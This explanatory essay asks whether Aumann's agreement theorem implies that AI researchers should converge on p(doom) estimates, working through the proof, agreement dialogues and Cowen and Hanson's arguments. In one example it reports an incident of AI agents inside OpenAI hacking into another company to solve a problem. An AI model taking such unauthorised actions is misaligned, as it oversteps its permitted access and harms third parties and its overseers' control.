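# Does Aumann's agreement theorem require experts to converge on AI catastrophe risk?

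## The expert split over AI catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity. An AI catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction, or an equally lasting collapse or loss of human control. The concerned are people who give such a catastrophe a substantial probability this century. Some of them think it is nearly certain if companies keep building more capable systems with present methods. The skeptics give it a very small probability, and some of them do not worry about it at all. People usually call an estimate of this probability p(doom).

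In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions, and who know one another's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. AI researchers publish their conclusions about catastrophe risk and read one another's, yet they still disagree. It helps to know how far apart they are, and whether they are answering the same question, before asking what the theorem implies for them.

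### Estimates from individual researchers

Many of the current figures date from September 2026. Early that month, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on whether AI systems will keep to human intentions as they grow more capable), supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Hubinger called this a personal view and later added that the risk from today's models is low.

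Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of deep learning, told BBC Newsnight in the same month that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also records his next remark, that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton was calling the figure reasonable, which is a weaker claim than Hubinger's.

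Other people from the large laboratories go higher. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published this autumn. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and drew heavily on safety teams, so the series cannot show what laboratory staff in general believe. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

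Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives the highest estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that he puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that if a laboratory builds superhuman AI with present methods, the result is extinction.

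Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is at the other end. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to a Fortune interview of 1 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In 2025, Field had described his estimate as "effectively zero".

Several prominent participants cannot be placed on this scale. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, calls the present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity" but does not put a number on the current danger in his 2026 statements. Since 2008, the economist Robin Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky's expectation that a single AI system would rise suddenly. In 2024, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy.

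### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are better evidence of how experts disagree than interviews, because the people who speak to journalists about extinction are an unusual sample. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One version of the risk question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

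The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) repeats these figures and the exact question. A mean three times the median occurs when most answers are low and a minority are very high. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

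AI Impacts ran the next wave in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the main results. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

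Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. But only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes from high-level machine intelligence, with human extinction as the example, as IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports. Some respondents may not count disempowerment as extremely bad. It seems at least as likely that people asked for such a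 probability give a rough estimate, which shifts by several points with the phrasing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question itself. Wording doesn't come close to explaining a spread from 0% to 100% among people who answered the same survey.

### Credences and evidence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. For example, Hubinger's credence that AI will kill everyone within ten years is above 10%. A prior is a person's credence before they take a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is their credence afterwards. Bayes' rule relates the two, and it is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. A credence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1.

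Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives P(H | E), the probability of the claim given the evidence, as P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The same rule holds for the claim's negation. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

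Suppose a researcher has a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe this century. She then learns that several hundred AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, as happened in the summer of 2026. She judges such an incident four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not (the number four is invented for illustration). Her odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises her credence to about 31%. A skeptical colleague who starts at 1% and accepts the same likelihood ratio goes from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 3.9%.

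Both have reasoned correctly from the same news, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to about 27. Her odds were eleven times his before the incident and still are, because evidence that both people have and interpret in the same way never changes that ratio. A great deal of evidence in one direction would eventually push both credences so close to 0% or 100% that the difference stopped mattering. Short of that, the gap closes only if one of them learns something the other already knew, or if they change their minds about what the evidence means or what their starting credences should have been.

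### Whether two estimates concern the same event

Aumann's agreement theorem holds that Bayesians with a common prior, and common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, must have equal posteriors. Those conditions are demanding, and the theorem has a more basic requirement, that the credences be about the same event. If two people are estimating different things, the theorem doesn't limit how far apart their estimates can be. The estimates above vary a good deal in which event they are about.

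| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | "zero concerns" | extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | extinction | a decade | none stated |
| Hubinger | over 10% | extinction | a decade | none stated |
| Irving | about 50% | extinction | none stated | none stated |
| Williams | 70% | extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
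| Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe | none stated | none stated |
| Yudkowsky | no number | extinction | none stated | someone builds superhuman AI with present methods |
| AI Impacts, 2024 wave | median 10% | extinction or severe disempowerment | none stated | none stated |

Outcomes cause the most confusion, because writers use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and call a harm existential when recovery is impossible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, sets the threshold at a million deaths, about one person in eight thousand, or $100 billion in losses. By that standard, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome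 by 2030. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* sets this result beside Hinton's 10%, as though the two were comparable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a still lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Its median expert gives that a 62% chance, which LeCun could accept without worrying about extinction.

Loss of control is distinct from extinction, because humans could permanently lose control and still survive. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The AI Impacts question covers "extinction or disempowerment", so a person's credence in that must be at least as high as their credence in extinction alone.

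Disagreement about the conditions behind an estimate is harder to see. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish p(doom), the probability of human extinction this century, from p(doom | TAI), the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose one person thinks transformative AI is 10% likely this century and 90% likely to kill everyone if it comes, while another thinks it is 90% likely to come and 10% likely to kill everyone if it does. If AI can cause extinction only by that route, both have a p(doom) of 9%, even though they disagree about how likely transformative AI is, how dangerous it would be, and what anyone should do.

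One person could consistently accept both Williams's 70% and Hinton's 10%. Williams's figure is the chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, while Hinton's is the chance of extinction within ten years. If *q* is the chance that there is no regulation or slowdown, Williams's figure implies that the chance of extinction within three years is at least 0.7 × *q*. Extinction within three years is also extinction within ten, so accepting Hinton's figure as well requires 0.7 × *q* to be at most 0.10, which means *q* can be at most one in seven. The person would therefore have to be at least about 86% confident that governments or companies will step in. Whether Williams and Hinton disagree depends on the prospects for regulation or a slowdown, which neither figure covers.

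Hubinger's and LeCun's estimates cannot be reconciled this way. LeCun's "zero concerns" describes an attitude, and attitudes are a poor guide to probabilities. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, and points out that a person can worry mostly about other things and still think the risk more than negligible. But Field describes LeCun's view as "effectively zero", which can generously be read as anything up to 1%. LeCun's statement has no deadline, so it covers extinction at any time, and his credence in extinction within the next decade cannot be higher. On that reading, LeCun gives extinction in the next decade a probability of at most 1%, while Hubinger gives it more than 10%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than eleven, and neither man has attached a condition that would explain the difference.

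Each camp also knows what the other thinks. In his interview, three weeks after the September warnings, LeCun called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Hubinger's company, "deluded". LeCun's own view has been public for years. Yet the two camps do not converge, which raises the question of what, if anything, has gone wrong.

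## What the agreement theorem proves

The theorem comes from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Given a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors, it holds even if the two people based their posteriors on quite different information and neither knows what the other's was. The proof takes a few lines, and Aumann wrote that he published the paper "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. The strong assumptions are in the framework, so it needs more discussion than the proof.

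### States, priors and information

The framework begins with a set of possible states of the world. A state is a complete description of everything relevant to the question, including what each person has learned. In one state, for example, AI causes a catastrophe, Hubinger has seen one set of experiments, and LeCun has seen another. Exactly one state is the true one. An event is a set of states, so "AI causes a catastrophe" is the set of all states in which that happens.

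Both people start from the same probability distribution over the states, called the common prior, *p*. They therefore share more than a starting credence in the disputed claim H. The likelihood ratio of any piece of evidence E also comes from *p*, because P(E | H) is the fraction of H's probability that lies in states where E occurs. Two people with a common prior therefore agree in advance on how to weigh every possible piece of evidence. As Aaronson points out in *The Complexity of Agreement*, a 2004 computer science paper, they would even give the same probabilities to the possible readings of an ambiguous sentence. If two people have seen the same evidence and weigh it differently, then in this framework they have different priors, or one of them has miscalculated.

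A partition represents what a person can learn. It divides the states into cells that do not overlap. She learns which of her cells contains the true state, and she cannot tell the states inside that cell apart. Her posterior for H is the prior probability of the part of H that lies in her cell C, divided by the prior probability of the whole cell:

P(H | C) = p(H ∩ C) / p(C)

Take nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The event H is {3,4}, and the true state is 1, so H is in fact false. Alice learns that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of those three states is in H, so her credence in H is 1/3. Bob learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and his credence is 1/2. In other states they would have had other credences:

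| If the true state is | Alice's credence in H | Bob's credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0 | 0 |

### Common knowledge

Alice and Bob know each other's credences before either of them speaks. Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and in all three Bob's credence is 1/2. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and in all four Alice's credence is 1/3. So they disagree even though they have the same prior, know each other's credences, and have made no mistake. Aumann uses a similar four-state example to show that the theorem fails if people merely know each other's posteriors.

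Alice and Bob lack common knowledge of their credences. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Bob cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, Alice's cell would be {4,5,6}, and she would think the state might be 5 or 6, where Bob's credence is 0. So Bob knows Alice's credence, but he does not know that she knows his.

Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, uses a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads to show that making a fact common knowledge can have consequences even when everyone already knows it. In the version with two children, both are muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks whether either of them knows that her own forehead is muddy, and neither does. When he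 asks again, both do, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen that and known the answer the first time. Without the announcement, which made the fact common knowledge, the teacher could have repeated his question forever and learned nothing.

Aumann's formal definition of common knowledge replaces the endless chain of "she knows that he knows" with a procedure that stops. The procedure starts with the true state and adds every state that Alice cannot tell apart from it. It then adds every state that Bob cannot tell apart from any of those, and keeps alternating between Alice and Bob until the set stops growing. The resulting set is a cell of the meet of the two partitions, the finest partition in which every cell is both a union of Alice's cells and a union of Bob's. An event is common knowledge if it contains this entire cell.

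Starting from state 1 in the example, Alice's cell gives {1,2,3}. Bob's cell adds 4, Alice's then adds 5 and 6, Bob's adds 7 and 8, and Alice's adds 9. The meet therefore has a single cell containing all nine states. So before they talk, Alice and Bob have no common knowledge about which state they are in, although each has narrowed it down to three or four.

### The proof

Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for H is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Then Alice's posterior is *a* in every state in M, including the states that she herself can rule out. M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, C₁, C₂ and so on, and in each of them:

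p(H ∩ Cⱼ) = a × p(Cⱼ)

Adding these equations together for all the cells in M gives:

p(H ∩ M) = a × p(M)

M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same steps give p(H ∩ M) = b × p(M). Since p(M) is greater than zero, *a* equals *b*.

In words, each person's posterior, averaged over M, must equal the probability of H within M. If both posteriors are constant across M, both must equal that probability. In the nine-state example, the averages match even though the credences vary. Alice's credence is 1/3 in six states and 0 in three, and Bob's is 1/2 in four states and 0 in five. Both average 2/9, which is the probability of H because H contains two of the nine states. They can disagree in state 1 only because their credences vary across M, and common knowledge of the credences rules out that variation.

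The argument assumes that each person knows the other's partition. Aumann holds that this does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state already includes how each person gets information in it. Aaronson accepts that answer but raises a difficulty. To reason about everything the other person might know, each would need a brain able to represent all the relevant states of both brains, including its own. He leaves the puzzle unresolved, though he thinks only a small part of what people know would matter for any one conversation.

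Aumann was less sure about the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, which amounts to assuming a common prior. Aumann wrote that his result might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect one another's opinions do disagree. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people may also suspect one another of systematic errors in reasoning.

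### Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

The theorem concerns people whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how people could make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. In the version restated in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023), two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current posteriors for H and nothing else. If the number of states is finite, they always reach agreement after a finite number of turns.

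After each announcement, the listener keeps only those states in her cell in which the speaker would have announced that number. If B(ω) is Bob's cell in state ω, and a(ω) is the posterior Alice announces there, Bob's new cell is:

B′(ω) = B(ω) ∩ {ω′ : a(ω′) = a(ω)}

An announcement that conveys new information splits at least one cell, perhaps one that does not contain the true state. Ideal reasoners never forget, so split cells never merge, and with finitely many states, only finitely many splits are possible. Once no further announcement would split a cell, the posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, they are equal.

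Alice and Bob need four announcements:

| Announcement | States eliminated | Reason | States remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

The third line matters most because Alice, by repeating 1/3, tells Bob that the state is not 4. If it were 4, she would have started with the cell {4,5,6} and eliminated 5 and 6 after hearing Bob's 1/2. She would then have known that H was true and announced 1 instead. Bob therefore drops state 4 from his cell, which leaves {1,2,3}, and his credence falls to 1/3.

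Alice and Bob learned nothing new from the first two announcements, since each already knew the other's credence. Bob's announcement of 1/2 still mattered, for the same reason the teacher's did. After hearing it, Alice would have changed her mind if the state had been 4, so Bob could learn something when she didn't.

Alice and Bob tell each other their credences but not their evidence or reasons. Bob works out what Alice has seen from the number she announces, because he knows what she would have announced in each state. In state 4 the conversation would also have opened with 1/3 and 1/2, but Alice would then have announced 1, and Bob would have followed her. The same opening credences can therefore lead to agreement on 1/3 or on 1, so Alice and Bob are not bargaining their way to a number between 1/3 and 1/2.

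A credence also may not show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and start out treating every bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and has a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, while the other gets tails and has a credence of 1/3. When they announce these credences, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But suppose neither knows how many tosses the other has made. A credence of 2/3 could come from a single head, or from three heads and a tail. Each may then reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, so one exchange may not be enough for them to agree. They have to keep announcing their revised credences until they match.

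For this reason, publishing two estimates is not enough for the theorem to apply. When Hubinger and LeCun state their credences in public, they may make their credences at the time common knowledge. But the theorem concerns the credences they hold after each has taken into account the other's credence, the other's response, and so on. Bob, for example, was right to keep his 1/2 after hearing Alice's 1/3.

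Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that for any number *n*, two ideal reasoners can repeat the same two conflicting figures *n* times and then agree. In their 2023 paper, they showed that almost any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a perfectly rational exchange. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4, so even matching figures don't necessarily mean that the exchange is over. A transcript of two experts repeatedly disagreeing therefore cannot by itself show that either of them is irrational.

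The one exception is that if someone announces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the other person must agree at once, because certainty amounts to a claim of proof. Some respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered 0% and others 100%. If those answers are taken literally, a person who answered 0% and a person who answered 100% cannot both be ideal reasoners with a common prior, whatever they know about each other, because the true state would have to lie both inside and outside H. But a person who writes 0% on a survey form more likely means that the chance is very small.

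When ideal reasoners exchange estimates, an onlooker who hears only their announcements should expect the next estimate to equal the last one on average. In the nine-state example, an onlooker who hears Alice's opening 1/3 knows that the state is one of 1 to 6. Bob will answer 1/2 in four of those states and 0 in the other two, so his expected answer is also 1/3. People who argue about politics or AI do not behave like this, since an onlooker can usually predict that each will stay on their own side. Aaronson makes a stronger claim, that if Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance by 2050 and Alice replies with 90%, Alice herself should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. The nine-state example shows that this is too strong. Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she is certain that Bob will say 1/2, although her own estimate is 1/3. The averages match over all the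 states that her announcement leaves open, and she can privately rule out some of those. The weaker claim about an onlooker is enough for Aaronson's bound on the length of conversations.

### Agreement and pooled evidence

If Alice and Bob had instead told each other everything they had seen, combining {1,2,3} with {1,2,3,4} would have left {1,2,3}. Both would then have had a credence of 1/3, the same figure they reached by exchanging probabilities. In other cases, two people who exchange probabilities can agree on a different figure from the one they would reach by sharing all their evidence.

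Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and H is the event that the two coins match. Each has a credence of 1/2 in H, whatever their own coin shows. Neither learns anything when they announce these credences, because both would have said 1/2 however the coins had landed. Their credences are equal and common knowledge, and further exchanges of probabilities will not change them. But if they told each other how their coins had landed, both would know whether H was true.

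Experts who agreed on a 10% chance of AI catastrophe could be in the same position, with decisive evidence split between them. Even so, their agreed credence would on average be at least as accurate as the one either of them started with. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites two papers from 2023 on the conditions under which people who agree reach the same credence they would have reached by pooling their information. Where those conditions fail, people who want the best estimate have to share their evidence as well as their credences.

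### How long agreement takes

Aaronson began with the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long, but his own results led him to reject it. He asks how many announcements two people need before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. They need at most 1/(δε²), however much each of them knows. To come within 25 percentage points with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 announcements; to come within 10 points with probability 9/10, at most 1,000. The proof tracks the average square of their estimates, which cannot exceed 1. As long as they are further from agreement than the target allows, each announcement raises this average by more than δε². The computation is much harder. Aaronson shows that agents with limited computing power can imitate ideal reasoners by adding a little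 random noise to their announcements, but the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε and δ both at 1/2, a very loose target, his bound exceeds 2^36,864 steps. He expects better methods to need fewer steps. He concludes that complexity is not a fundamental barrier, which his bound on announcements supports better than his bound on computation does, and that the origin of people's priors deserves more attention.

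Collina and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form, 1/(δε²) rounds, without assuming ideal reasoners. They require only a kind of calibration. For example, on the days when one party says 70% just after the other has said 40%, the event should happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other pair of figures. People and machine learning models could meet that standard in medical diagnosis, where cases are plentiful and outcomes become known, but nobody can build up such a record on human extinction. For a single question, the paper goes back to assuming two Bayesians who share a known prior.

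### The conditions

If Hubinger and LeCun satisfied all the conditions below, their credences would be equal. Since they are not, at least one condition must fail:

1. **Same event.** Both credences concern the same set of states, with the same outcome, deadline and assumptions about what people do in the meantime.
2. **Common prior.** Both people start from the same distribution over all the states. They would hold the same credences if they had the same information, and they agree on the likelihood ratio of every possible piece of evidence.
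3. **Bayesian updating.** Each person's credence is exactly what the prior implies, given everything that person has learned. This includes whatever can be inferred from the other's announcements.
4. **Known information structure.** Each person knows what the other would have learned in every possible state, and can therefore work back from a number to the evidence that might have produced it.
5. **Sincere reports.** Each person announces the credence he or she actually holds, and the other trusts the announcement. The proof doesn't mention speech, but people who learn one another's credences by talking depend on this.
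6. **Common knowledge of the posteriors.** The credences that are common knowledge are the current ones, after each person has fully responded to the other. Weaker forms of this condition yield approximate agreement.

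## How the theorem became a norm for honest disputants

Aumann's theorem describes ideal reasoners without prescribing how anyone should reason. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, two economists at George Mason University, were largely responsible for turning it into advice. They knew that real people do not meet Aumann's conditions, but they argued that much weaker conditions lead to nearly the same result, and that people who keep disagreeing usually break rules of reasoning they expect everyone else to follow.

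### Cowen and Hanson's argument

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, call a disagreement honest when the people involved respect each other's relevant abilities, and each takes the other's stated opinion to be his best estimate of the truth, given his information and effort. Their argument against such disagreements runs as follows:

1. Honest truth-seekers with a common prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they fall well short of Aumann's ideal.
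2. Real people knowingly go on disagreeing all the time, and few of them are lying.
3. The best explanation is that people have different priors, and in particular that each starts out believing that he reasons better than others.
4. People criticize that kind of belief when they see it in someone else.
5. Most disagreements therefore come from people violating their own standards, which makes the disagreements dishonest.

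They introduce the theory with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John would agree with her if he had her information, his different answer is a sign that he noticed something she missed. She has no reason to trust her own impression more just because it is hers. If her eyesight is better, they should both give her impression more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, they can combine what they know about that too.

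Several later results relax Aumann's assumptions. John and Mary do not need to know each other's exact estimates. If it is common knowledge that John's estimate is at least as high as Mary's, the two must be equal. They can also have biases, as long as each has a "rational core" that corrects for them, as a sensible chief executive discounts what self-interested subordinates tell her. Hanson extended the result to "Bayesian wannabes", people who lack the computing power to work out what an ideal Bayesian would believe but try to get as close as they can. If they make a few simple calculations, they can agree to disagree about a matter of fact only if they would also agree to disagree about something to which private information is irrelevant, such as a distant digit of pi.

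John and Mary also don't have to be certain that they are both honest and have heard each other correctly. Mary's credence is a weighted average of what she would believe if something had gone wrong and what she would believe if nothing had. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that something has gone wrong, and they would agree if nothing had, their credences can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

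That limit rules out less disagreement when the probabilities are small. By the same arithmetic, a 9-point gap between credences of 1% and 10%, roughly the gap between LeCun and Hubinger, could arise if each person saw as little as a 9% chance that something had gone wrong. A 98-point gap, such as the one between 1% and Yampolskiy's 99%, would require both people to be almost sure that something had gone wrong.

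None of these extensions removes the need for a common prior, as Cowen and Hanson acknowledge. Theorists disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Some allow no differences, and others think a prior is no more open to criticism than a taste. Cowen and Hanson avoid settling this by asking whether disagreements are honest instead of whether they are rational. To answer that, they need to know only which differences in priors people themselves consider acceptable.

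In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. A person's opinions also depend on accidents such as mood and how someone first framed the question. If everyone trusts the opinions his own accidents gave him more than other people's, there will always be disagreements. Yet people readily complain about a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator who picks his own son for an award. They usually accuse such people of sincerely believing what suits them, rather than of lying.

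The weakest step is the claim that self-favoring priors explain most disputes. Cowen and Hanson argue that DNA could store a general belief in one's own superior reasoning, but not a separate opinion on every topic people can argue about. But it could equally store other general attitudes, such as wariness of powerful new technology, which would be enough to divide people over AI. Cowen and Hanson accept that honest disagreements of this kind can exist, and a general account of self-favoring priors can't show whether the AI dispute is one of them.

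### How rare meta-rational people are

Meta-rationality means judging well how far to trust one's own reasoning compared with other people's. Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they honestly seek the truth, form their opinions as though they understood the theory of disagreement, and keep to the standards most people uphold. If two such people recognized each other as meta-rational, none of their disagreements would come from each thinking himself the better reasoner.

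The paper estimates how many pairs of this kind should exist. If each of *N* people has *C* long conversations with others chosen at random, there are *CN*/2 conversations. If a fraction *f* of people are meta-rational, both speakers are meta-rational in a fraction *f*² of those conversations, so the expected number of pairs is:

f² × C × N / 2

If two million academics each have a thousand conversations, and one person in ten thousand is meta-rational, the formula gives ten pairs of meta-rational people who have talked with each other. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs outside cult-like or fan-like relationships. They conclude that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or unable to recognize each other, and that nobody has much reason to feel sure of being one.

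Ten pairs among two million people would be easy to miss, and the paper reports no systematic search for them. If one academic in a hundred were meta-rational, there would be 100,000 pairs, which would be much harder to miss. So the calculation is decent evidence that meta-rational people are uncommon, but poor evidence that they are rarer than one in ten thousand. It also concerns people who avoid this kind of disagreement on every topic, so it doesn't rule out two researchers who reason well together about AI but badly about politics.

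Cowen and Hanson's advice is milder than their diagnosis. They tell each disputant to ask how sure he can be that he, and not the other person, is the one seeking the truth at that moment. They do not tell people to split the difference, since there are many ways to define a middle position and people disagree about those too. Emotional arousal and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments may be signs of self-deception, but Cowen and Hanson warn that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs count against their opponents.

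### The theorem in rationalist writing

The paper thanks Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Yudkowsky for their comments. All three took part in the online discussions about reasoning and AI that later centered on the forum LessWrong, whose members often call themselves rationalists. In 2001 Finney complained on a mailing list that the known methods for reaching agreement were impractical for people because they required too much detailed knowledge about the world. In his reply, Hanson (2001) was already telling people that if they can predict their disagreement with someone, they should treat it as a systematic bias and move their beliefs in the opposite direction.

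Finney himself later defended the idea in *Agreeing to Agree*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the theorem is obviously wrong as a description of how people behave, but he found it useful as a norm. He was struck by how hard people look for loopholes in it when they cheerfully admit to being overconfident in general. He acknowledged that the common prior assumption is a real loophole, but still concluded that to hold out against someone's disbelief, he had to see that person as irrational and biased. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because the other person may have a different prior, or the two may not have finished exchanging what they know.

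On LessWrong, the theorem's conditions became easier to forget. The wiki entry *Aumann Agreement* mentions common priors in its opening sentence, but then leaves them out and says that two honest seekers of truth who believe each other to be honest "quickly reach agreement". It adds that the frequency of disagreement about simple facts "should strike fear into the heart of every aspiring rationalist". An older entry, *Disagreement*, is more cautious and says that outside prediction markets, people can probably only approximate such agreement through careful discussion. The wiki's talk page for *Aumann's agreement theorem* records a 2009 decision to give the theorem and its "intuitive gloss" separate pages because only the theorem is mathematics.

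The informal version also reached people outside the forum. In a 2022 Stanford GSB podcast, the finance professor Jonathan Berk told a business audience that if people still disagree at the end of a discussion, somebody in the room is making a mistake.

In *Bayesian Judo*, Yudkowsky recounts using the theorem in a dinner-party argument about AI. Another guest said that AI was impossible because only God can make a soul. Yudkowsky pressed him on whether a working AI would then disprove his religion, and the man suggested that they agree to disagree. Yudkowsky answered that Aumann's theorem forbids this, and that when two people disagree, at least one of them "must be doing something wrong". The man retreated to claiming that Yudkowsky could not make something eternal. Yudkowsky had never thought he could, so he declared that they had reached agreement, as the theorem requires.

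The theorem did not require this. The two men very probably had different priors about God, and they ended up agreeing on a claim that neither had disputed at the start. The party story is funny, but it also shows how the theorem can be used to stop an opponent from leaving an argument.

### Whether the conditions are too strong for real people

Many readers object that people are neither rational nor honest enough for the theorem to apply to them. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2015), illustrates the danger of deferring to such people with Winston Smith, the hero of George Orwell's *1984*. Smith decides that his interrogator O'Brien has already considered and rejected every idea Smith has ever had, so Smith must be mad. Caplan answers that the theorem applies only if both men are meta-rational. If O'Brien is not, Smith is trusting his own judgment too little, and O'Brien's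 use of torture to argue is further evidence against his credibility.

Either side can use this escape, though, by declaring the other irrational. Cowen and Hanson would ask for evidence that a neutral observer would accept. O'Brien's torture is evidence of that kind, but his disagreement alone is not.

*Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, a LessWrong post, adds that people need to share the same model of one another's rationality as well as the same prior about the topic. Strictly, the common prior already includes that model, because a full description of a state includes how well each person reasons. A dispute over whose judgment is more reliable can therefore be a dispute over priors, even if it seems to be about character.

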